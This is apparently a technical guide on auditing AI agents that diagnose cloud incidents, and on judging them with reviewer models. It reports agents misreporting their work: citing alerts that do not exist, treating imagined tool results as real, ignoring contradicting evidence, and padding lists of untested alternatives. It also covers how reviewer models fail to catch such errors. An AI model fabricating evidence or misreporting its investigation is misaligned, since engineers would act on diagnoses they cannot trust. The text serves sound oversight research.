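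For each suspected component, the reviewer should check whether any of its dependencies were also failing. If the cart service's errors are refused connections to the inventory service, the investigation has to continue to the inventory service. If several services report the same database error, the database they share is a more likely root cause than any one of them.

Unaffected services can also help locate a fault. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes an application that suddenly became almost ten times slower on Google's hosting platform. The engineers considered a platform fault less likely because other applications on it were unaffected. Comparing similar services also helps with noisy metrics, because a spike that appears in all of them is weak evidence that any one of them is at fault.

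The component with the most errors may not be the root cause, and the faulty component may have no errors, as in the inventory case. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes dismissed an empty endpoint list, an absent Pod or missing logs as a lack of evidence, when the absence was itself evidence of the fault.

The map of dependencies can be incomplete too. Many tools build it from distributed traces, so it omits any service that does not produce them, such as closed-source software or a new service not yet set up for tracing. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) calls these services blind spots. Because of them, a path that fits the map may stop one step before the real cause. These services often have metrics and logs that the reviewer can check directly. TORAI uses this data to rank possible causes without a call graph, and it placed the true cause among its top three in all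 ten real incidents tested.

Failures can also spread between services that don't call each other. For instance, two programs on the same node may compete for its processor. Lu and colleagues therefore included shared resources as links in their reference paths, and a reviewer should do the same.

### Checking that the cause came first

In each link, the cause must also come before the effect. The timestamp test for memory and errors works for any two events along the path, but configuration needs a different source because a query for a Service's selector returns its current value, not when it changed. The empty endpoint list in the sample record proves only that the list was empty at 10:02:26. To show that the mismatch between the selector and the labels came before the frontend's errors, the agent needs a record of when either one changed.

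Deployment and configuration histories show recent changes, which Google recommends looking at because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. A change shortly before the first error is a good lead, but it may be a coincidence. A faulty setting can also have no effect for weeks until a Pod restarts and reads it, so the relevant event may be the restart.

The agent should also compare the incident with a healthy period to rule out problems that existed before it. Lu and colleagues found that 26% of failed investigations with Sonnet and 52% with Qwen made no such comparison. Only 4% and 9%, respectively, failed to check that the cause came before the symptom. A reviewer with little time should therefore look first for untested links and missing comparisons, which were much more common than unchecked timing.

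### Separating the diagnosis from its nearest rival

A complete path can still fit more than one cause. The reviewer should identify the alternative cause that explains most of the same observations, then look for a result that would differ between the two causes. Google describes the ideal test as one whose result supports one group of explanations and rules out another.

If an application cannot reach its database, the network may have failed or the database may be refusing connections. Google suggests logging in to the database with the application's credentials, since a successful login would show that the database is accepting connections. A ping (a test of whether a machine responds) may help to rule out a network failure. The engineer should run it from the application's machine, because a firewall might block a ping from elsewhere and make a working network look broken.

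In the currency service case, a close rival explanation is a faulty readiness check, the test Kubernetes uses to decide whether a Pod can receive requests. If the check uses the wrong port, healthy Pods can fail it and leave the Service with no usable endpoints. An agent that stops after M1 and M2 has not ruled this out, since the Pods might have both required labels and still fail the check. Finding that the Pods lack env=production would both complete the evidence and eliminate the rival explanation, because the selector cannot match Pods without that label, whatever the result of the readiness check.

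Sometimes the evidence needed to confirm a root cause is unavailable. The logs may be gone, or the only useful test may be too risky to run in production. Google warns that engineers often have to settle for probable causes, because several factors may have combined and reproducing the failure could cause more downtime. In such cases, the agent should report what evidence is missing instead of presenting the diagnosis as confirmed.

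In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built this option into an agent. The agent can end an investigation as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A case counts as resolved only if the leading explanation has strong support, no important conflicts and no missing evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. When a case stalls, the agent still gives the best explanation so far, the alternatives and the checks it recommends next.

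On 66 real incidents, JustDiag scored 57.7 for its answers and 50.5 for its process, while the same system without these features scored 51.0 and 44.0. JustDiag finished 62 cases, compared with 65 for the other version, and used about 40% more tokens. The gains are modest and depend on a judge's scores. But an engineer who gets a report that lists the Pods' labels as unknown can find them with one query.

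## Checking whether the agent tested other explanations

A reviewer can look for a test that distinguishes the diagnosis from the closest alternative only if someone has thought of that alternative. An agent that never considered a faulty readiness check will not list it as ruled out, and the observations in its trajectory may all be accurate but only support its first idea. The reviewer therefore has to audit the agent's search, including the queries it never made.

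### Reconstructing the search

The hypotheses recorded with the tool calls give the reviewer a first list of explanations. For each one, the reviewer can write down a result that would count against it, then look for a call that could have produced that result. In the currency service investigation, the agent raised the first two explanations below, and a reviewer might add the other two.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it | Relevant call | What the call returned |
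|---|---|---|---|
| currencyservice crashed | Running Pods with no recent restarts | Call 2 | Running Pods, 0 restarts, so a crash is unlikely |
| The selector excludes the Pods | A Pod with both required labels | Call 5 | No such Pod, so the explanation stands |
| A faulty readiness check keeps the Pods off the endpoint list | Pods that do not match the selector anyway | Call 5 | No Pod matches, so the check makes no difference |
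| The frontend calls the wrong address | The correct address in the frontend's configuration | None | Unknown |

Call 5 confirms one explanation and rules out another, so a reviewer should not demand a separate query for every alternative. The agent did not check the frontend's address, but this does not undermine the diagnosis, because calls to a Service without endpoints fail even if the address is correct. If the address is also wrong, though, the errors will continue after someone fixes the labels, so the agent should report that it did not check the address.

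Kim and colleagues' agents often skipped a relevant metric or component, so the reviewer also needs a list of what the agent never queried. A script can limit the list to components within two links of the symptom in the dependency graph. Most of these components will still be irrelevant, so the reviewer should ask whether any result from querying each one could change the diagnosis.

An auditor can also check the shorter list of steps in the agent's own plan. Riddell and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it should find out which machines host three services but looks up only one. They also suggest simple rules for choosing among alerts, such as starting with the component whose alerts came first, were most frequent or appeared in several kinds of telemetry. If an agent investigates one copy of a login service when another copy had the same alerts earlier, it should give a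 reason.

Finally, the reviewer looks for observations that contradict an earlier claim and checks whether the diagnosis still depends on that claim. In another of Riddell and colleagues' examples, an agent blames a cache for discarding data. A later tool call shows that the cache is normal, but the agent still blames it in the final answer.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol for recording how research agents revise their hypotheses. It gives two possible explanations for a record in which the agent's early favourites survived. Either those hypotheses deserved the agent's confidence, or the agent did not test them severely enough. A reviewer can tell which by checking whether any of the tests could have counted against the favoured hypothesis. Counting the tests is not enough, since one agent in the paper, which followed a planning-style design, spent 83% of its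 steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs.

### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues measured how often such failures occur and whether they correlate with wrong answers. Their study, published in January 2026, covers 48,000 simulated runs on two datasets. One has 152 faults from GAIA, a collection of telemetry from a microservice application, and the other has 148 faults from OpenRCA's online market.

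The experiment used a simplified task so that reasoning could be studied separately from data processing. Software had already turned the telemetry into alerts, such as one for a metric that moved more than three standard deviations from its average. The agents could use six tools to explore a graph of the system, but they could not write code. Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a fault type, a propagation path and a justification.

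The six open models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), two versions of Qwen 3 (4 billion and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Command R+ (104 billion) and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion). Riddell and colleagues used three workflows: ReAct, plan-then-execute, and a single pass in which the model received all the alerts and the whole graph and answered without tools. The distilled model could not call tools, so it ran only in the single pass.

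Accuracy was low. On GAIA, the best configuration had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. On OpenRCA, the best configuration scored 9%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The single pass often matched or beat the two agent workflows, which the smallest models struggled to run. With plan-then-execute, Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) hit execution errors, such as reaching the step limit, in 87% of runs.

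From a close reading of 170 outputs, the researchers defined 16 types of reasoning failure in three groups. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers checked a small sample of its labels. Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, the thesis behind the study, gives the share of investigations with each failure:

| Group | Failure | What the agent does | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-then-execute |
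|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Insufficient evidence | Relies on weak or unspecific evidence | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| General | Spurious cause | Claims a causal link that nothing supports | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert that does not exist | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| General | Wrong order of events | Puts the cause after the effect | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| General | Anchoring | Settles on one hypothesis early and neglects others | 4% | 24% | 18% |
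| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes incompatible statements | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Specific to RCA | Arbitrary choice of evidence | Follows some alerts and skips others without a reason | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Specific to RCA | Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service without evidence specific to it | 38% | 29% | 24% |
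| Specific to RCA | Misread metric | Gets the meaning of a metric wrong | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Specific to RCA | Confused source | Blames the component that reported the symptom | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Procedural | Stalled repetition | Repeats plans or reasoning without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Theorises at length when it could check | <1% | 22% | 21% |
| Procedural | Simulated results | Treats an imagined tool result as real | 0% | 7% | 6% |
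| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | <1% | 5% | 13% |
| Procedural | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a figure | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Procedural failures varied widely between models and were most common in small ones. Failures specific to root cause analysis varied less. Riddell takes this as a sign that larger general-purpose models follow instructions better but still lack knowledge of how systems fail.

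### Which failures went with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues used two measures to compare investigations with and without each failure. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers among investigations with the failure, and *p*₀ the share among those without it.

Risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Relative risk = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Suppose 50 investigations show anchoring and 10 of them are correct, while 60 of the 150 without anchoring are correct. Then *p*₁ is 20% and *p*₀ is 40%. The risk difference is −20 percentage points, and the relative risk is 0.5, so investigations with anchoring are half as likely to be correct.

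Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, stalled repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. Riddell and colleagues report that, for each failure, correctness was at least 15 percentage points lower when it was present, with a relative risk below 0.55, whether the agent was judged on the component, the fault type or both together. Anchoring had the largest risk difference for the fault type and for both together, and arbitrary choice of evidence had the largest for the component.

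There is less evidence on failure to update than on the other three. With ReAct, the failure appeared in only about 45 of the labelled investigations, and the thesis's chart of risk differences for finding the component omits it.

The failures "confused source" and "insufficient evidence" seemed to go with better results because agents had to submit three hypotheses. An investigation counted as correct if any of its hypotheses was right, and it counted as having a failure if any of them had it. An agent could therefore put the right answer first and still be marked with a failure for a weak third guess that blamed the component reporting the error. Riddell and colleagues noticed models straining to come up with extra hypotheses in this way. A list of alternatives at the end of a report can also be padding, so a reviewer should check for tool calls that tested them.

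Some associations also depended on the workflow. Excessive speculation and simulated results were correlated with better answers in ReAct but much worse ones in plan-then-execute, where they often occurred alongside execution errors.

None of these figures shows that a reasoning failure caused a wrong answer. Hard incidents or weak models may lead to both repetition and wrong answers. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, was among those with the most anchoring, and the two measures compare raw shares without adjusting for the model. The instructions to GPT-5 also call the correct answer "context only", which suggests that it was given the answer when it labelled the reasoning. If so, it may have been more likely to find faults in investigations that ended in a wrong answer.

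By late 2026, all six models were small or old. Each run also had a single fault and a prepared set of alerts, so it was simpler than most production incidents. The associations may therefore be stronger or weaker in current agents, but the same four habits are still worth looking for.

### Do newer models still get stuck?

Newer models have some of the same problems, as SREGym's agents showed when they settled on the first plausible anomaly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models in November, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched small collections of short, fictional documents to answer factual questions. This task is very different from diagnosing a cloud incident, but it let Xiao and Yu change one thing at a time.

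In one of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of search results contained a document that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, agents were more likely to adopt that answer, by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in nine of the ten models, but in only one when they gave the models all the relevant documents in full, without a search.

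They also began some runs with a record of ten steps along a dead end. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after this record than after an equally long but neutral one. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 for the other seven. Telling the agent that somebody else had done the work made no detectable difference. Handing a stalled investigation to a second agent may therefore achieve little if that agent receives the first agent's notes.

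A third experiment added a user's mistaken suggestion and a request to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Xiao and Yu detected no loss with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The GPT-5.6 models mostly went wrong during the search, because their queries returned contrary documents much less often. Keyword search may partly explain this, since a query that repeats the suggested name finds documents containing it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened a contrary document, but their accuracy still fell.

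A reviewer can use the same distinction to decide what to do next. If the agent never retrieved the contrary evidence, someone needs to run the missing query. If the evidence is already in the log, someone needs to reconsider what it means rather than run another query.

Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed results. The instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points, although the model opened contrary documents hardly any more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a structural alternative for diagnosing faults in vehicle software. Only one of the analyst models sees the causal theory given in the problem report. That model must look for evidence for and against the theory, which is then judged on the same terms as the other analysts'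 hypotheses.

Agents also fail to act on contradictory evidence they have already retrieved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

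Some systems noticed that they were in a loop and made a new plan. They typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the loop returned in another form. A reviewer should therefore compare beliefs as well as actions before and after a change of plan. The results look bleak partly because the sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected itself and succeeded. A Claude model did the labelling, and Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report how well its labels agree with human ones.

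### Why more data sometimes made the diagnosis worse

An agent can sometimes diagnose incidents better with fewer kinds of evidence. Riddell and colleagues tested agents that used metrics, logs and distributed traces by withholding one kind of alert at a time. Removing metrics typically lowered accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points, and removing logs lowered accuracy on the fault type by up to 13. Removing traces often helped, raising the share of fully correct hypotheses by up to about 6 points and the share of valid propagation paths by up to 28.

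They found two reasons when they read the investigations. The many noisy alerts from distributed traces hid rarer but more important signals. These alerts also drew the models' attention to which service called which, and away from other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on.

This is not a reason to stop collecting distributed traces, because the agents already had a graph of the system's dependencies, which many teams have to build from those traces. A path also counted as valid if all its links existed in the graph, even if the fault had not spread that way. Newer models may handle the volume better. Riddell suggests giving models a summary instead of many individual alerts, such as a note that one service has become a bottleneck.

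To judge how well an agent tested its diagnosis, an auditor should count the results that would have been different under a rival explanation. The number of sources is a poor measure. In the inventory case, cart's error rate, its error logs and the failed spans from its calls would all have shown that cart was failing. These three kinds of telemetry describe one symptom and cannot show whether the fault is in cart or in a service it calls. A single query for inventory's endpoints could distinguish the two.

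### JustDiag: keeping the rivals in the record

Much of this audit is easier if the agent records its alternatives as it works. JustDiag, the system that can end a case without declaring it resolved, does this in five steps:

1. A coordinating model proposes two to four hypotheses based on the incident report and early telemetry.
2. It breaks each hypothesis into claims that the data can support or contradict, and gives each claim a high, medium or low priority.
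3. Specialist agents, such as one for storage and one for networks, query the telemetry. For each claim they check, they return a verdict of "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient", with a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. Software multiplies each confidence by 1.5, 1 or 0.75, depending on the claim's priority. A hypothesis's score is its total support minus its total contradiction.
5. The system decides whether to stop. Besides conflicts and missing evidence, it considers how many of the leading hypothesis's claims have a verdict.

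For example, if a specialist contradicts a high-priority claim with a confidence of 0.8, the hypothesis loses 1.2 points. "Insufficient" verdicts do not change the score, but they stay in the record, along with rejected hypotheses and conflicting findings.

One of Bi, Jiang and colleagues' cases shows the benefit of these records. A server had a surge of connections, very high load and slow storage. A version of the system without the records identified the disk as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag's leading hypothesis was that the connections had overloaded an application, which was close to the engineers' own account, but it ended the case as stalled. It kept the storage and memory explanations in the report and noted that it needed one more test to separate the leading hypothesis from its closest rival.

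The leading hypothesis had 67.27 points in that case, while its rivals had −5.85 and −15.00. These scores are not probabilities, so the gap doesn't show how likely the leading hypothesis is. A single verdict can add at most 1.5 points, so the 23.85 points for one of the claims required at least 16 verdicts. Repeatedly checking a favourite claim raises its score, even if every check uses the same data. A reviewer should look at the separate observations behind a score before relying on it.

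Another case shows that an explicit record can omit the engineers' explanation. JustDiag attributed the incident to a disk saturated with writes and marked the case as resolved, with every claim checked and no important conflicts. The engineers had concluded that a burst of incoming traffic exhausted the server, but the only alternatives JustDiag recorded were a processor problem and a memory-swapping problem. The agent had viewed 20 of the 53 available metrics. Bi, Jiang and colleagues present the case as a clean resolution, and the engineers' account may not be right. But the agent had checked only the claims it had generated, so the reviewer still needs an independent list of what it did not query.

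JustDiag made modest gains in the main test, which used incidents from a large data centre. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had metrics as their only telemetry. GPT-5.4 scored the answers against accounts written by engineers. JustDiag took 457 seconds and 34 tool calls per case, compared with 316 seconds and 24 calls for the version without the records. The process score favours a system that produces such records, so the improvement in the answers is the stronger evidence.

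Bi, Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and reran it on ten incidents:

| Version | Answer score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| Without verdicts on claims | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| Without links to evidence | 49.1 | 35.4 |
| Without competing hypotheses | 55.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the competition slightly improved the answers. In a separate test on the same ten incidents, runs with two hypotheses scored 63.6 for the answer, while runs with four scored 53.2 and took almost three times as long. Scores varied by about 20 points from one incident to another, so ten incidents are too few to determine how many rival hypotheses an agent should consider. Still, the results give teams a reason to ask for one or two serious alternatives with real tests rather than a long list.

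### Warning signs, ranked by the evidence

The ranking below gives the most weight to signs that several studies found, and more weight to studies of root cause analysis than to studies of artificial search tasks. A sign is a reason to run the missing query or reconsider an observation before acting, but it is not enough to reject a diagnosis.

| Warning sign | What to look for in the log | Evidence |
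|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent considered only one explanation | No call had a result that could have refuted the diagnosis | Strong: among the largest drops in correctness in Riddell and colleagues' study, and newer agents in SREGym also fixed on the first anomaly |
| 2. The agent left a contradiction unanswered | The diagnosis relies on a claim that a later observation contradicts | Strong but less precise: at least 15 points lower correctness in a small number of cases, and common in failed investigations that Lu and colleagues read |
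| 3. The agent chose its evidence arbitrarily | It skipped earlier or more frequent alerts, or dropped planned checks, without a reason | Moderate: at least 15 points lower correctness, mainly from one study of older models |
| 4. The agent stalled | It repeated queries or plans, or made a new plan around the same belief | Moderate: at least 15 points lower correctness, partly because small models broke down; Xiao and Yu found that dead ends also hold back newer models |
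| 5. A person's suggestion became the diagnosis | The suggested cause appears in the first queries, and no query looks elsewhere | Limited: large effects in some models and none detected in others, all in artificial tasks |
| 6. The agent listed alternatives but did not test them | The report names rivals that no tool call examined | Limited: Riddell and colleagues saw agents pad their lists, but did not measure the effect separately |
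| 7. The agent used few kinds of telemetry | It read only metrics, for example | Mixed: Kim and colleagues count this as a flaw, but removing distributed traces often improved accuracy |

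## Using a second model as a reviewer

Ordinary code can find repeated queries and claims without a source, but it can't judge whether an agent had a good reason to stop investigating a suspected cause. Engineers rarely have time to read a whole trajectory during an outage, so a team may give this work to a reviewer model, a second language model that reads the trajectory and judges it. The reviewer can misread data just as the agent can. Before relying on the reviewer's approval, a team needs to know how often it approves a wrong diagnosis.

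### Writing the instructions

A model told only to rate the investigation has to choose its own standard. Kim and colleagues developed narrower questions in two stages. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, first looked for problems of any kind in the agents' runs and reported what it found. The researchers merged these problems into their 12 types of failure, and Claude Code then checked the runs again, answering a yes-or-no question for each type.

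Riddell and colleagues gave GPT-5 more guidance. Their prompt defined each of the 16 types of failure and gave an example, the signs to look for and a rule for applying the label. GPT-5 also had to quote the text behind each verdict. For example, to decide whether an agent had fabricated evidence, it searched the alerts up to three times for the item the agent cited, then pasted the claim next to the matching alert or wrote "NO MATCH FOUND", so an engineer can check the verdict in seconds.

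One rule in the study's prompt may have distorted the counts. GPT-5 was instructed to skip the remaining checks on a hypothesis after finding fabricated evidence behind it. It found such evidence in roughly half of the investigations, so misread metrics and similar failures may be more common than the study reports. A team that wants a full list of problems should leave this rule out.

For the currency service, one item in a reviewer's instructions could look like this:

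- Question: Did the agent read both the selector and the Pods' labels before it diagnosed a mismatch?
- Definition: Both values must appear in tool results. The agent's own statements do not count.
- Example of a "no": The agent reads the selector and infers from the empty endpoint list that the labels differ.
- Required quotation: The line with the selector and the line with the labels, each with its call number, or "not found".

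### What the reviewer has to read

A reviewer that reads only the final report can't tell a grounded diagnosis from an ungrounded one, because the two reports may be identical. Mohammadi (2026) measured this problem in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer support desk. A program took correct runs and planted one error in each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of error left the final reply unchanged.

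The reviewer was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. When it was given only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four kinds of error, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not help identify errors. When it was given every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

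The reviewer's instructions also affected how well it separated faulty runs from correct ones. When the model checked each step, it flagged faulty runs 100 percentage points more often than correct ones. When it could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference was 69 points. Even when checking each step, it rarely compared the reply with the evidence. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, using four wordings. The step-checking reviewer caught one wording all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A team should therefore ask separately whether the log supports each statement in the agent's final report.

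A reviewer's access to the evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three reviewer models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items a reviewer flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. On a set of claims with source documents, the reviewers scored 0.57–0.59 without seeing the documents and 0.78–0.80 with them.

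A reviewer can work from relevant excerpts instead of the whole source. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, reviewers given the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The tests used ordinary text, such as summaries and answers to questions, so the figures may differ for telemetry.

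The reviewer could start with the agent's claims about the incident and the raw observations the agent cites for them. It also needs to search the rest of the log, because an agent that ignored contrary evidence will not have cited it.

Teams usually choose a reviewer from a different model family, since language models can favour their own output. GPT-5 was not among the six models that Riddell and colleagues tested. Kim and colleagues used a Claude model to review five agents, one of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. That agent had the highest rate of misinterpreted data, so any favouritism is not obvious, but the study did not test for it.

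### How two studies checked their reviewers

| | Riddell and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 |
| Amount reviewed | 3,073 trajectories | 1,675 runs |
| Human check | Two authors examined 30 of the trajectories | The researchers say they verified every classification |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.92 | Not reported |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

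κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people examine 30 investigations for anchoring, each finds it in six, and they agree on 28. Their observed agreement is 28/30, or about 0.933. If each had said "yes" to a random 20% of cases, they would agree about 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.933 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.79. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

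A kappa of 0.92 is very high, but Riddell and colleagues do not make clear whether it measures the authors' agreement with each other or with GPT-5. If it measures their agreement with each other, it shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that GPT-5 applied them correctly.

Thirty cases is also a small sample. A reviewer that made no mistakes on 30 randomly chosen investigations could still be wrong on almost 10% of all investigations. Rare failures are even harder to check, because one that affects 5% of investigations would appear only once or twice in the sample.

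GPT-5's prompt also included the true root cause, which a reviewer working on a live incident would not have. The study does not show how well GPT-5 would have done without that information.

Kim and colleagues' check sounds more thorough, but they do not say how many classifications they changed. Just the seven questions about the agents' reasoning produced nearly 12,000 answers, and they say inspecting every run by hand is infeasible. If they checked only the failures that Claude Code reported, they would have removed false alarms but not found the failures it missed.

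A stronger design has experts and reviewer models judge the same items separately. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the same 60 items as the human experts, using the same rubric and order. The plan was to report agreement for each expert-model pair, and to keep the two models' results separate because Sonnet 5 had also written the hypotheses. The plan included both raw agreement and a chance-corrected measure, which can be low when nearly all the ratings are alike.

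### Auditing past incidents with the answer in hand

Once engineers know the cause of an incident, a reviewer can also check whether the agent had enough information to find it. Gopal and Krishnan built such an audit in July 2026 and applied it to 70 cases from OpenRCA's online market. The auditing agent received the true cause, the original agent's reasoning and all the unusual readings that software had extracted for the faulty component. It could also query logs and distributed traces. It then tried to build a chain of evidence to the true cause and compared it with the original reasoning.

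If the evidence was available but the agent still got part of the answer wrong, the audit called the error a reasoning gap. It blamed missing data only if none of its sources contained the necessary signal. These were its verdicts:

| Part of the diagnosis | Correct | Reasoning gap | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Fault type | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

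Reasoning gaps accounted for 120 of the 130 errors. In one case, the first measurement of the shipping service's disk reads was 2,410 MB, about 155 times the checkout service's 15.5 MB. The agent listed the shipping service as a suspect and noted "very large fs reads", but did not record the number. It then dismissed the shipping service's problems as a downstream effect because they had started later, and blamed the checkout service.

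The count of ten errors attributed to missing data is a minimum. Suppose five services slowed down at the same moment and nothing in the data distinguished the faulty one from the other four. An auditor that knows the answer can start from the right service and build a plausible chain to the symptom. The audit would then count the agent's error as a reasoning gap, even though nobody could have picked that service without knowing the answer.

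"Missing" here means only missing from the extracted data, since the extraction step may have dropped a signal that is in the raw telemetry. In one case, the software used a single threshold for resent network packets across the whole cluster and recorded nothing unusual on the machines that hosted the faulty service.

To check the audit, two reliability engineers judged 30 of the audited items without seeing the audit's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 85% of the items that both decided. Chance would have produced about 60% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.625. Their kappas with the audit were 0.704 and 0.920. Gopal and Krishnan also report the uncertainty in these values, such as a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.00 for the 0.704. The human check is especially important because the same model, GPT-5.2, made the diagnoses and audited them.

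Distinguishing reasoning gaps from missing data helps a team decide what to fix. A reasoning gap calls for better instructions or a better model, while missing data calls for more telemetry or a different extraction step.

### How many wrong diagnoses get through

Suppose an agent makes 100 diagnoses, 30 of which are wrong, and a reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

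1. Of the 30 wrong diagnoses, the reviewer flags 24 and passes 6.
2. Of the 70 right diagnoses, it flags 10.5 on average and passes 59.5.
3. In total, 65.5 diagnoses pass, and 6 of them (9%) are wrong.

If the reviewer shares some of the agent's blind spots and detects only 40% of the wrong diagnoses, it approves 18 wrong diagnoses and the same 59.5 right ones, so 23% of the diagnoses it approves are wrong.

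The general formula uses *w* for the share of diagnoses that are wrong, *d* for the share of wrong ones the reviewer flags, and *f* for the share of right ones it flags:

Share wrong among those passed = *w*(1 − *d*) / [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

| Situation | Passed | Wrong among passed | Flagged | Wrong among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong, no reviewer | 100 | 30% | 0 | – |
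| 30 wrong, reviewer detects 80% | 65.5 | 9% | 34.5 | 70% |
| 30 wrong, reviewer detects 40% | 77.5 | 23% | 22.5 | 53% |
| 13 wrong, reviewer detects 80% | 76.6 | 3% | 23.4 | 44% |

The reviewer with blind spots flags fewer diagnoses, so it may seem to be working better. The last row uses the error rate of the best agents in Bi and colleagues' October tests. With an agent that accurate, more than half of the reviewer's flags are false alarms, and engineers may start to ignore them.

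### When two models make the same mistake

A second reviewer helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong diagnoses and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that are correlated:

Share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

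Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each reviewer misses 20%, both miss the same 4% when their errors are uncorrelated, 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26, and 9.8% when it is 0.36.

One study tested 15 open-weight models on the same true and false claims. Using probes that read the models' activations, it found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another kind of probe they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Picking a reviewer from another family is a sensible precaution, but a more accurate reviewer is likely to help more.

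Agreement between two models can also be weak evidence that a claim is true. In the worst result for the models' text answers, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge fixed claims independently, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and passing cases from one to the other helped little. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same model, which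 tripled the running time without a measurable gain.

A team can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about contradictory statements. For example, it can ask the agent and the reviewer, in separate prompts, whether memory rose before the service errors began and whether the service errors began before memory rose. The two statements can't both be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about at least one. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in text answers. It can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

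A direct query or a calculation in ordinary code is often a better check than a second language model. If two models give different answers about a Pod's labels, listing the labels settles the question.

### Measuring a reviewer before relying on it

A team can estimate *d* and *f* from incidents whose causes it knows. Engineers first have the agent diagnose recorded incidents, either their own or the stored failures in Wang and colleagues' Cloud-OpsBench. They mark each diagnosis as right or wrong and each investigation as complete or incomplete. The reviewer then judges the same trajectories without the true cause in its prompt.

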